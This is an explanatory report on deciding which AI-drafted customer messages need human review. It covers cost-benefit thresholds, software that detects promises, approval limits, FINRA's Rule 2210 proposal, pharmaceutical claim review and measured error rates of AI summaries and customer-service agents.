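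The renewal date is correct but still needs work before the hotel sees it, because a customer who reads only "renews 1 September" may miss the cancellation deadline. The statements about the feature and the credit need a check even in the internal version, because the employee may repeat them on her next call.

The last line is also incomplete, because ten per cent could mean £240 of the hotel's quarterly bill or £960 of its annual bill. The system cannot choose an approver until somebody finds out which one the hotel asked for.

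Suppose the employee wants to send the whole summary to the hotel. If the document takes the tier of its riskiest line, none of its five lines can go out until the head of product and whoever can grant the credit have approved it. The hotel may wait two days for a balance that a program could have confirmed in a second. Longer documents are held up more often. If 3% of lines need approval and they are scattered at random, 14% of five-line summaries contain at least one such line, as do 46% of twenty-line summaries.

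The supplier could instead remove the two risky lines and send the other three as soon as their checks are done. This works when the lines are independent, as the renewal date and the feature are, but it works badly for the credit. If the hotel's manager asked for compensation, a reply that gives the full balance and ignores her request looks like a refusal. The supplier could replace the credit line with "Your request for a credit is with our finance team", as long as somebody has passed it on.

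Removing a line can also change the meaning of what remains. In "We have applied it to your next bill", "it" might refer to a credit mentioned in the previous sentence. If that sentence is cut, "it" could seem to refer to an invoice mentioned earlier. The shortened text is a new draft, so the system should classify it again before release. As a working rule, the supplier can cut a risky line if the customer didn't ask about it, and hold the whole message if the line answers her question.

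### When does a review pay for itself?

The tree still does not specify how large a promise must be to need human review. A short calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a harmful error, *d* the share of such errors that a review catches, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the cost of one review.

Expected cost without review = p × L

Expected cost with review = c + p × (1 − d) × L

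Review is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, a review catches 60% of those errors, and each review takes eight minutes at £30 an hour, which costs £4. A review then breaks even at L = £4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about £333. On these assumptions, reviewing the bakery's £60 waiver would cost £4 and save 72p on average.

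But the 2% is an average over all drafts, and the company should use the error rate for the kind of draft being assigned. If one in five AI-written waivers has no approval, break-even falls to about £33, and checking a £60 waiver is worth the money. The value of *d* is just as uncertain, and measured catch rates vary widely. The cost of checking should include the delay to the customer and the time lost when a reviewer rejects a correct draft.

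The same reasoning applies to the choice between a quick review and a thorough one. Suppose a thorough review costs £12 and catches 80% of errors. It costs £8 more than the £4 review and catches another 20% of errors, so it is worth the extra money when 0.02 × 0.2 × L exceeds £8, or when the loss L exceeds £2,000. With these figures, the supplier would have three tiers, with no review for losses below £333, a quick review for losses up to £2,000 and a thorough review above that.

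The formula can give a badly wrong answer if the company enters an average loss. Suppose a wrong statement would cost £50 in 999 drafts and £100,000 in the thousandth. The average is about £150, well below the £333 threshold, so the company reviews none of them. Yet a £4 review of the thousandth draft would save £1,200 on average. The company has to identify that draft by its content before averaging any losses.

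Even a correct calculation of average loss can mislead when a single mistake could ruin the company. If there is one chance in 20,000 of a mistake that costs £100,000, a review that catches 60% of such mistakes is worth £3 on average, less than the £4 it costs. A small firm with £80,000 in the bank might still pay for the review. It also has no reliable way to tell one chance in 20,000 from one in 5,000. Setting a fixed limit on the possible loss, above which somebody always reads the draft, is safer than relying on an estimate of *p* that nobody can test.

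When many messages could repeat the same error, the value of a review should be calculated for their shared source rather than for each message. If a mailing gives 8,000 customers a wrong discount worth £5 each, reviewing any single message is worth 6p, so none of them qualifies for review under the formula. Reviewing the template is worth £480, because it protects against a loss of £40,000. Companies may miss this when an AI system words each message differently. The messages then share no template, but they may all repeat the same outdated policy page, and someone should review that page.

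The formula doesn't apply where the law requires a review, because a firm that skips a compulsory check breaks the law even if the message was accurate. The formula also leaves out wrongful refusals unless the firm counts the harm to customers in *L*.

A company could ask an AI model to estimate *p* for each draft, but Sharma and colleagues found that this can go wrong. In one test, a missed phishing email carried the same penalty as 20 false alarms, so the best rule was to flag any email with more than about a 4.8% chance of being phishing. A commercial model called Jev gave almost every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500. On the ticket-priority task, using Jev's probabilities to minimise the expected penalty led to more than twice the penalty of taking its top answer. Some weaker models did better with the penalty-based rule, because their top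 answers were often wrong. Before relying on such estimates, a company should check whether about 5% of a sample of drafts that the model rated at 5% contain an error.

### Can software recognise a promise?

At high volumes, software has to apply most of the tree. Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models are the main options.

*Fixed rules* look for patterns such as a pound sign, a percentage or the word "guarantee". They are fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a draft. Sharma and colleagues found that simple pattern rules sent 99% of their test tickets to the right team, but they built the tickets from templates with clear cues, which promises often lack. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes earlier research which found that legal obligations often appear in conditions and exceptions, where simple patterns miss them. A business equivalent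 would be "If the seal hasn't arrived by Friday, there's nothing to pay."

Rules tuned on employees' emails may also work less well on AI drafts. In *The Deontic Gap* (2026), people giving advice used words of obligation such as "must" and "have to" about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while eleven AI models used them 13 to 34 times. The study did not measure "we will", the phrase that matters most for a company's promises, but its results are a good reason to test a keyword list on AI-written text before trusting it.

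A *trained classifier* learns from examples that people have labelled. Researchers usually judge one by its *precision*, the share of flagged sentences that it was right to flag, and its *recall*, the share of relevant sentences that it found. The *F1 score* combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026), in *EURO-5K*, trained classifiers to find duties to report to an authority in 136 EU legislative acts. The best reached an F1 score of 0.89, and training on more than about 3,000 sentences improved results little. However, two people who labelled sentences independently agreed only moderately (0.613 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A company whose managers disagree about what counts as a promise would have the same difficulty, and the managers would have to resolve it themselves.

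On other collections of regulatory text, these classifiers still detected reporting duties and correctly excluded most other kinds of rule. This narrowness suggests that a classifier trained on refund emails might miss promises about delivery dates.

*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject of business promises. It describes a competition to find promises in companies' sustainability reports. The best system scored 0.823 on the English passages, but about three-quarters of those passages contained a promise, which made a high score easier to reach. In the Chinese data, where 42% of passages contained a promise, the strongest single system found only half of the promises, and 79% of the passages it flagged contained one. A combination of systems that gave priority to "promise" answers found 62% of the promises, but only 69% of the passages it flagged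 contained one. The combination is probably the better choice for a company that worries more about missing a promise than about an unnecessary review.

*Language models* can follow a written definition without thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues defined which statements count as commitments and had GPT-6.1 Sol look for them in other models' replies. Measured against human labels, its precision was 94% and its recall 69%. If 100 of the invented company's 2,000 daily drafts contained a promise, a detector with the same precision and recall would flag about 73 drafts, 69 of them correctly, and miss 31 promises. Reviewers with time for 200 drafts could handle a much more sensitive detector. Precision at the company might be lower, because Tang and colleagues deliberately included many replies with commitments in their sample, and false alarms make up a larger share of flagged drafts when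 promises are rare.

Tang and colleagues' definition of commitment also excludes any text that an assistant drafts for someone else to send. That suits their purpose, since the assistant itself is not promising anything, but a company that copied the definition would exclude most of its sales emails. Their detector's recall was only 20% when they compared it with an existing set of labelled conversations that used a broader definition.

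Language models have trouble with both obvious and subtle wording. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding words of obligation to a sentence made every model tested more likely to classify it as an obligation. *ESGPT* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, using a paragraph from a company report about training, testing and approving staff for safety-sensitive work. The expected answer was that the paragraph contained a commitment, but GPT-5.1 and three other general models answered no because it had no explicit words of promise. A model trained on such reports gave the expected answer. This is a single example, and people could reasonably disagree about it. But the oven supplier's statement "Every oven passes a two-hour test before dispatch" has the same form and could well be a warranty.

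Finding the relevant passage may be harder than labelling it. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), the best precision for finding legal terms was 86% and the best recall was 84%, each with a different model. The models then correctly labelled every term they had found as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. A company should therefore test its detector on whole emails, because testing it on preselected sentences would overstate its accuracy.

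A company can also write its own rules and have a model check each reply against them. Hoover and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it scored 73.1 out of 100 (F1) on 543 test conversations. LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter designed mainly for harmful content, scored 13.1, so a general filter can't replace one that checks replies against the company's own rules, such as those on refunds. Accuracy also depends on how a rule is worded. When Sharma and colleagues reworded a ticket-priority rule without changing its meaning, the strongest model's accuracy changed by as much as 24 percentage points. The person writing a question such as "Does this email promise anything?" should try several versions on labelled drafts, keep the best, and test again after any change to the model.

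Fixed rules are better suited to checking amounts and dates. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that sends doubtful contract revisions to lawyers, and it had trouble with increased budgets and changed milestone dates. A program that compares two numbers doesn't have this problem. It is probably most sensible to have a language model find sentences about credits, prices and dates, then have an ordinary program compare each figure with the records and the company's limits.

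### Limits the company already has

Many companies already restrict who may grant a discount, issue a refund or sign a contract, and they can use these limits as thresholds for AI drafts. This allows finer sorting than Patel's single approval step for refunds, because a draft can go to the person who would have to approve the same promise from an employee.

Suppose the oven supplier's support staff may waive or credit up to £50, team leaders up to £500 and the finance manager any amount. The bakery's £60 waiver needs a team leader's approval. The hotel's credit needs a team leader's approval if it is £240 and the finance manager's if it is £960. A salesperson may give up to 10% off an oven, so the draft with a 12.5% discount goes to her manager. Using these limits means the supplier doesn't have to invent a new risk scale, and staff already know the figures.

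These limits won't always match the break-even formula. With a break-even loss of £333, a £60 waiver isn't worth reviewing, but the £50 limit still requires approval. The limit should take precedence, because companies also set such limits to prevent fraud and favouritism, which the formula leaves out. If team leaders are approving hundreds of correct £60 waivers, the supplier can openly raise the limit, but it shouldn't let the AI system ignore a limit that its employees have to follow.

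Limits set for people can be too generous for software. A £50 limit per credit is meant for an employee who grants a few credits a day. An AI system that drafts 500 credits of £50 a day could commit the supplier to £25,000 without exceeding it, so the supplier also needs a daily limit on the total. A percentage limit on discounts should also have a cash ceiling, because 10% off one $9,600 oven is $960, but 10% off an order for 40 ovens is $38,400.

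Signing limits need adapting for email. A company may let only directors sign contracts worth more than £50,000, but a salesperson's email can form a contract of that size without a signature. The threshold should apply to the value of the promise, whatever kind of document contains it.

Discount and signing limits also rarely cover delivery dates, future features or promises not to supply a competitor. The supplier has to name someone for each of these, such as the operations manager for dates and the head of product for features. If nobody is allowed to promise an unfinished feature, no reviewer can approve "Multi-site reports by June", so the system should take the line out of anything addressed to a customer.

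## How do regulated industries tier statements to customers?

The oven supplier can choose its own thresholds, but brokerage firms in the United States have less freedom. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation they belong to, decides which messages a supervisor must approve before customers see them. Its Rule 2210, which predates generative AI, is a form of output tiering. In July 2026 FINRA proposed leaving most of these decisions to the firms, partly because AI has made the current rule hard to apply.

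### Three classes of message

Rule 2210 sorts written messages by who receives them and, for ordinary investors, by the number of recipients. This table is based on three definitions from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

| Class | Readers | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Not required |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Required, with exceptions |
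| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only, such as insurance companies | Not required |

The approval must come from a *registered principal*, a supervisor qualified and registered with FINRA for that role. Firms write their own procedures for reviewing the other two classes, and these can rely on checks after release.

Some retail communications do not need approval before use either, as FINRA (2026) explains in Regulatory Notice 26-14, which contains the July proposal. The exceptions include posts on interactive online forums, such as replies in a comment thread, and messages that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. A broker therefore does not need a principal's approval to tell all its customers that its offices will be closed on Friday.

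Messages in all three classes must be fair and balanced, and none may contain a false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading claim. The oven supplier's scheme has no equivalent to the ban on promissory claims, which mainly concerns investment results. The supplier sends a promise to someone with the authority to make it, but no principal can approve "This fund will earn you 8% a year, guaranteed."

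In 2005 FINRA's predecessor, NASD, proposed a similar threshold for existing customers, under which a principal would have to approve any letter going to 25 or more existing retail customers within 30 days. NASD proposed this because it had found that some letters encouraged customers to buy mutual funds, variable annuities and other securities without meeting its advertising standards, according to a comment letter from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body. The Institute supported the change.

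A threshold of this kind works well against advertisements disguised as letters, but the number of readers is a poor guide to how much one of them could lose. A broker's email suggesting that a retiree move all her savings into one fund is correspondence, so Rule 2210 does not require a principal to read it first, but a bland advertisement for the same fund needs approval if it goes to 26 people. Other rules fill part of this gap, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which applies to a recommendation made to a single retail customer.

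A broker's version of the bakery email might say, "We will waive your $60 transfer fee." Because it has one reader and recommends no investment, it would also go out without a principal's approval unless the firm's own procedures required it. Rule 2210 protects investors from misleading sales material but is much less useful for finding promises that cost the firm money.

### One chatbot, several classes

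FINRA has no separate class for chatbots. Plyler (2025) explains in a legal blog post on FINRA's annual oversight report that a chatbot's output can belong to any of the three classes, depending on its audience and distribution, and that the firm must review and keep it accordingly. For example, if a brokerage used the same chatbot in its customer app and in a portal for insurance companies, the output in each could belong to a different class.

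| Chatbot's answer | Readers within 30 days | Class | Must a principal approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your account was worth $18,240 at yesterday's close." | One retail customer | Correspondence | No |
| "Our bond fund is a good choice for regular income." | 400 retail customers | Retail communication | Yes |
| "Our offices are closed on Friday." | 400 retail customers | Retail communication | No, because it recommends and promotes nothing |
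| "Our bond fund is a good choice for regular income." | Three insurance companies | Institutional communication | No |

The second answer is difficult to classify because its audience depends on what customers ask, whereas the firm can count the addresses for a mailing in advance. If the chatbot gives the answer to 25 customers in June, each in a private chat, the firm can treat it as correspondence. If a 26th customer receives it within the same 30 days, it becomes a retail communication, and a principal should arguably have approved it before the first customer read it.

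The chatbot may also word the recommendation differently each time. If each wording counts as a separate message, the chatbot could recommend the fund to 10,000 people without producing a retail communication. If all the wordings count as one message, a principal has to approve it before anyone knows exactly what it will say. FINRA does not settle this in the notice, but it accepts that approval before use is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, both because of their speed and volume and because the correct standard depends on how widely a message is distributed and whether it recommends or promotes anything.

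The brokerage could avoid the problem by having a principal approve one answer about the bond fund and having the chatbot repeat it word for word. Customers whose questions don't quite fit that answer would get less help, but the firm would know what the principal had approved. For answers that vary, Plyler recommends testing the tool regularly and continuously monitoring prompts and outputs.

### Letting firms decide

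Under the July proposal, a principal would no longer have to approve every retail communication that falls outside the exceptions. FINRA would require each firm to write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories need approval before use. Research reports for retail investors would still need a principal's approval every time.

A firm that allowed some retail communications to go out without prior review would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, monitor whether staff followed the procedures, and follow up when they didn't. Every firm would have to keep evidence that it was carrying out its procedures and give that evidence to FINRA on request.

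The requirement to keep evidence makes it easier to discover when a firm has sensible tiers on paper but its staff release whatever they like. The training requirement fits AI less well, because staff may know the procedures while a chatbot's messages still violate them. FINRA's answer is that firms can use generative AI as part of a reasonable supervisory system if they vet, test and monitor it.

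Under the proposal, firms could still have a principal approve everything if they found that cheaper or more suitable. But according to Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026), in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, approval alone would no longer satisfy the rule. Today, a principal who signs 300 messages in an afternoon may meet the approval requirement even if some of them break the content standards. The proposal would let FINRA also ask whether such a procedure is reasonably designed to catch those messages.

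The proposal could also give AI a larger role in reviewing messages. Some commenters had told FINRA that requiring a principal to approve messages does not fit with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve them. A firm's procedures would still have to provide for review by a qualified principal, but the firm would have more choice about when it happens. For example, software might check every message before release, and a principal might read a sample at the end of the week.

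FINRA would also drop the distinction between static and interactive social media. Currently, a principal must approve a static post before use, while a firm can supervise a real-time conversation more flexibly. The distinction is unclear when only the author can edit a post but anyone can comment on it. It is also a weak measure of risk, since an unqualified influencer can mislead people in either format.

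### FINRA's eight factors

Firms would consider eight factors when deciding what to review. The examples in the table are invented.

| Factor | A message that might need closer review |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's or employee's familiarity with it | An explanation of a complicated fund that the firm started selling last week |
| Qualifications and experience of the preparer, including paid contributors and people who endorse the content | A post by a paid influencer with no financial training |
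| Whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services | "This is a good month to buy our bond fund." |
| Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company | An email advertising a sister company's life insurance |
| Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person | "Since you retire next year, consider this fund." |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | "Our fund beat its three main rivals." |
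| Medium and distribution method | A video on a public social network |
| The firm's or employee's history of problems with particular products, services or methods | An email about annuities, after a review found errors in earlier ones |

The list has no weights or thresholds, and firms can add to it. Several of its factors, especially tailoring and audience, overlap with the general criteria for the oven supplier's drafts. It omits the money at stake, whether an error can be reversed, and whether the firm's own records support the statement. A brokerage that also wanted to control fee waivers and refunds would have to add these factors.

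Unlike the supplier's criteria, FINRA's include who produced the message and how well earlier messages turned out. When an employee asks an AI system for an email and sends the result, it is not obvious who produced the message. FINRA suggests that firms may consider the qualifications and experience of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool.

Two comment letters differ on this. The International Council for Derivative Trading, which certifies professionals in derivative markets, wants the factor to focus on the reviewer of record, because AI separates writing a message from reviewing it (ICFDT 2026, letter of 18 August). The Council has an interest in the answer, since it also issues a credential for people who oversee AI. In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta, who works on model risk and writes in a personal capacity, focuses mainly on whether a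 firm can show that it controls the system producing the messages.

The Council's approach suits an email that a named employee reads and sends, but it is of little use for a chatbot whose individual replies no one reviews. Gupta's question is better for the chatbot, and the firm would need to answer it with test results, records of changes to the chatbot's instructions, and evidence that someone can stop the chatbot.

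### Account balances and position summaries

The proposal does not create a lighter tier for factual account messages, but FINRA asks firms what difficulties they have in supervising and keeping records of them. Its question covers messages that mainly state facts and that a system writes without human involvement. Examples include account balances, summaries of a customer's investments, order updates, price alerts, and notices of how much the customer can borrow or spend on new investments.

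An AI-written account summary could fit that description, since no person writes it. Yet FINRA's examples resemble the output of ordinary software that copies a figure into a fixed sentence. If the ledger is right and the template works, "Your balance is $18,240" is right for every customer with that balance. A language model asked to summarise the same account might write "Your balance is $18,240, mostly in low-risk bonds", adding a judgement about risk that the ledger may not support.

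Any exemption should therefore depend on how the system produces the sentence as well as on its subject. A firm could release a balance automatically if a program copies it from the ledger, but separately check any explanation that a language model adds. The check matters even if the message contains no promise. A customer who reads that she has $5,000 available may place an order relying on that figure, and a balance the customer doesn't dispute can become evidence of an agreed debt under the doctrine of account stated.

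Keeping fewer records would be riskier than reviewing less. Suppose a brokerage generates a new summary each time a customer opens its app and deletes it when she closes the page. If she later complains that the summary gave the wrong balance, the firm can check its ledger for that day but has no record of what she read. Storing the text costs much less than having a person review it, so there is a good case for keeping records even of messages in the lightest tier.

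FINRA found that its members' most common use of AI was summarising text and extracting information, according to an alert in National Law Review. The alert also warns that employees may use AI to create their own account reports, sometimes to make poor investment results look better. An exemption for automatic summaries from the firm's own systems should not cover those reports, even if they look the same to the customer.

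### What do the filing figures suggest about the preparer?

Besides approving messages internally, brokerage firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, most of them within 10 business days after first use. During their first year, new firms must file widely distributed material at least 10 days before use. Firms must also file fund advertisements in advance if they contain certain performance rankings or comparisons that the firms published themselves.

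FINRA reports the results for 2023 to 2025. Its staff reviewed each filing and sent the firm a letter stating whether the material met the standards.

| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year filings, within the 4,501 | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons, within the 4,501 | 1,315 | 13% |

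It would be natural to conclude from the first two rows that FINRA demands advance copies of the right kinds of material, because those filings fail more than twice as often. But new firms account for the whole difference. About 1,080 of the 4,501 filings were noncompliant, and 889 of those were first-year filings. The rest can be worked out from these figures:

1,080 − 889 = 191 noncompliant filings

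4,501 − 1,295 = 3,206 filings

191 ÷ 3,206 = about 6%

Excluding first-year filings, material filed before use failed less often than material filed afterwards. New firms' filings failed more than eleven times as often as the other advance filings. This gives some support to FINRA's plan to include the preparer's experience among the eight factors, and to BCG's use of novelty in its lanes. The preparer probably affects the chance of an error, though perhaps not its consequences.

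It is unclear how much of the gap is due to inexperience. New firms must file all their widely distributed retail material, while other firms mostly file material about specified products, so the two groups submitted different mixes of material. The first-year filings also came from only 153 firms, and one firm could have repeated the same mistake in several documents. Comparing similar advertisements from new and established firms would be a fairer test, but the published totals do not allow it.

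FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant if it has any violation, technical or substantive, so a missing disclosure would count the same as an invented investment return. The 69% figure does not measure harm or the error rate of AI drafts, because FINRA did not track whether any investor lost money or separate AI-written material from the rest.

A principal had to approve each of these documents before the firm filed it, so for each noncompliant filing, the principal either missed the problems or thought the document was acceptable. These figures don't show how many bad drafts the principals had already stopped. Still, a 69% failure rate after approval suggests that review does little good if the reviewer is as new to the rules as the writer.

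The same problem could arise when a company introduces an AI drafting tool and asks the team that installed it to approve its messages. Replacing the model behind an established tool also, in effect, changes the preparer, even though the employees and the product name stay the same. It would make sense to review more of the new model's drafts at first, preferably using a reviewer who knows the company's policies well, and to review fewer as results come in.

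The filing data also show that much of such a trial period can pass before there is anything to review. A new firm's year of advance filing starts when its FINRA membership takes effect, but about 60% of firms that filed in their first year waited at least 91 business days, over a third of the year, before submitting anything. FINRA proposes to start the year at the first filing instead. A company testing an AI tool could likewise start the trial period at the first customer message, because reviewers can't learn from the tool until it is in use.

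FINRA's use of the fund-ranking figures is less convincing. It proposes that firms file these advertisements after use, and supports this by comparing their 13% noncompliance rate with the 24% rate for all advance filings. The advertisements look safe in that comparison largely because the 24% includes many failures by new firms. They fail somewhat more often than the material they would join, since about 10% of the 150,295 other filings about investment companies were noncompliant.

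With post-release review, readers can also act on a misleading statement before the regulator replies. In 2025 FINRA took an average of 15 business days to review material that firms had already used. If a firm files on the tenth business day, a misleading ranking could circulate for about five weeks before FINRA replies. FINRA accepts that investors may act on false information in the meantime, but considers the risk low. The present rule, however, delays compliant advertisements. In 2025 firms waited an average of 17 business days for a reply before using them.

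### Support, objections and the rule's status

Industry groups had been asking FINRA to revise Rule 2210 for some time. The notice lists letters from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, and from Fidelity, Robinhood and others. Their requests included closer alignment with the rules for investment advisers, clearer guidance on new forms of communication and faster FINRA reviews.

Practitioners who commented on the new proposal tend to support it because their firms produce far more messages than they used to. Sean Mannello, who supervises advertising at a brokerage, prefers a risk-focused approach over uniform review before use because retail communications vary in risk. He wants firms to be free to assign reviewers where they are most useful.

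Arroyave, who also supports the change, argues that FINRA has underestimated an earlier problem, which is that a firm cannot review or archive a message its systems have not captured. He also wants more guidance on governing the technology that does this work. His point about capture applies to any tiering scheme. If an employee pastes a customer's question into a personal AI account and answers from her own phone, the company's tiers make no difference.

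The alert in National Law Review describes a related risk. An employee might set up an AI tool to answer customer emails automatically, and one of those emails might contain a complaint that the employee has no authority to handle alone. FINRA's eight factors might not cover this risk, because they describe only the outgoing message and who prepared it.

State regulators are more cautious about giving firms additional freedom. In July 2025, before FINRA published this proposal, the North American Securities Administrators Association commented on a much broader review of FINRA's rules. It argued that changes should be narrow and targeted and should put investor protection first (NASAA, 2025). *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media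 and AI to communicate with the public.

The two sides disagree most about who should carry the risk while firms learn to work under the lighter tier. Requiring approval before use makes firms wait even when a message is correct, but under a lighter tier customers may read an incorrect message before the firm or FINRA notices it. FINRA argues that its training, surveillance and evidence requirements will prevent any material loss of protection. This prediction can't be tested with the filing data, because a principal had already approved the material in the sample.

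The comment period ended on 11 September 2026, and as of early November there was no known rule filing based on the notice. FINRA may revise the proposal, and the SEC would have to review it before it could take effect. Until then, the current approval requirement still applies, and the eight factors are a draft.

The SEC did approve a different amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October 2026. According to National Law Review, it allows brokers to present projected performance or targeted returns under several conditions. They must have procedures to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience, and must explain its assumptions and risks. FINRA has not yet announced when firms can start using the amendment. Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) adds that firms must keep records of where a projection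 came from. The amendment lets brokers tell some investors more, but keeps the requirement that a principal approve retail communications.

### Approved claims in pharmaceutical promotion

Drug companies usually organise their review around the claims in a document. In the United States, they generally send promotional material for prescription drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they first use it, so they do most of the checking before release themselves. Medical staff compare the claims with the clinical evidence, regulatory staff compare them with the drug's approved labelling, and lawyers look for legal risks. The industry calls this *medical, legal and regulatory review*, or MLR.

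There is no 25-reader threshold here. A company would normally send a leaflet through this process even if a sales representative planned to show it to only a few doctors, because one doctor may prescribe the drug to hundreds of patients.

Full review by three departments is slow, and much promotional material repeats what the company has said before. Some companies therefore keep a library of approved claims, each with its supporting evidence and any safety information that must appear beside it. A new leaflet made entirely from the library can go through a shorter review, while one with a new claim goes to the full committee. This is sensible as long as somebody removes claims from the library when the evidence or labelling changes.

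Reviewers on the shorter path still have to look at the whole document. Suppose the library contains "Relief within two hours", from a trial of a 20 mg dose, and "Fewer than 2% of patients felt drowsy", from a trial of a 10 mg dose. Each claim is accurate when read with its own reference. But a headline that combines them suggests that one dose offers both fast relief and little drowsiness, which neither trial showed.

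AI drafting makes reuse harder to control because a language model tends to rephrase. If it turns "may reduce the number of headaches" into "reduces headaches", it has written a stronger claim that nobody has approved. The safest way to use the shorter path is to let the model choose a claim from the library and have ordinary software insert the exact text. The oven supplier could do the same with baking rates and warranty terms. It could not reuse "We will waive your £60 late fee" this way, because approval for one customer's waiver does not extend to the next customer.

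## Does review catch the errors it is meant to catch?

The break-even calculation for review assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of harmful errors. In experiments, catch rates have ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on who is checking, what they can look up and how much they have already checked. The quality of the drafts varies almost as much.

### How often are AI summaries wrong?

Airbnb has published some of the measurements closest to the bakery's account summary. Its AI system writes short notes during a support conversation so that another employee can take over the case. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking these notes against an expert's audit of 522 cases. The expert judged whether each note was true to the conversation and recorded what the employee had promised.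 The published accuracy figures imply that about 5% of the notes were untrue in some respect and nearly 3% left out a promise.

In a separate comparison, human raters gave AI notes in English an average truthfulness score of 0.917, against 0.801 for notes that Airbnb's employees wrote themselves. The AI notes also scored higher in French and Spanish. Airbnb was assessing its own product, but the result is plausible because employees usually type notes while dealing with a customer. A company that checks every AI summary but not its employees' notes may be leaving the less accurate of the two unchecked.

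The developers found that notes in Spanish more often left out the solution an employee had offered. They attribute this to the language's many verb forms, such as "enviaré" (I will send) and "enviaría" (I would send). Confusing those two could turn a suggestion into a promise.

Models are better at copying figures than at interpreting them. *LATTE* (2025) used a language model to describe bank clients from statistics on their card transactions. Many descriptions left out the client's main spending categories, but those that mentioned them always got them right. When a description gave the share of days with a transaction, the figure was correct 92% to 99% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) covers the checking of figures from company accounts. One of its tests needed some faulty drafts from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, but all 120 drafts were correct.

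Models make more mistakes when they have to draw conclusions. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore company filings and record their findings. The filings did not support 5.0% of the findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 2.6% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although most of the models tested had no such errors. With medical records, models sometimes received only part of a patient's medication list and added drugs usually prescribed for the diagnosis. A business system that retrieves only the last ten entries on an account risks the same mistake. In a contact-centre example from *FECT* (2025), a model had to say why a customer had called. The recording contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the call was about "the management system".

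On this evidence, the £1,240 balance in the bakery's summary was probably safe, but the line "Late fee of £60 to be waived" was a concern.

Unusual records carry a further risk. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that small and medium-sized models invented about twice as much when the data they had to describe were not factual. One model was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the real date, despite instructions to preserve every value. The rate of invention was generally stable for large models. A small model might similarly replace a customer's unusual 90-day payment term with the common 30 days. Long files may also be riskier. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found that most models fabricated more answers as the supplied documents grew longer.

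The highest error rate comes from a small test in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), where 12 of 40 answers about supplied documents contained something invented. The rate was 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, 4 of 10 for Gemini and 2 of 15 for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. The errors came in clusters, with an average of four in each faulty Gemini answer, so a reviewer who finds one should read the rest of the draft more carefully.

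Newer models still have this problem when summarizing general text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The raters found the human summaries more faithful to the source, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. A reviewer therefore can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign of a wrong fact. The human summaries in these collections were probably written with more care than a busy support employee can manage, which would explain why Airbnb's comparison found the opposite.

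### The right result by the wrong steps

A support agent can reach the right result but break a rule in the process. Suppose a customer reports an unauthorised payment by phone and her bank requires written confirmation. Under Regulation E, the bank must tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. If two AI agents filed identical disputes but only one gave her this notice, a supervisor could not tell from the finished records which one had done so.

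In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, telecoms, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Another model played the customer. Each run received one mark for the result and another for following the required steps, such as giving notices and avoiding misleading promises.

| Model | Right result | Right result and right steps |
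|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| All 840 runs | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Four-fifths of the runs with the right result had a fault in the steps, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would have approved 466 faulty runs. The gap was widest in banking, where 94% of runs reached the right result but only 6% also followed the steps. The simulated customer had to confirm the details before anything was submitted. That protects against a wrong amount, but a customer can't tell that a notice is missing if she has never heard of it.

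These scores probably make the agents look worse than they are, because a run counted as failed if any item failed, however minor, and the study used its newest models as judges instead of agents. Software engineers turned the regulations into checks. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, contributed funding and one of the researchers.

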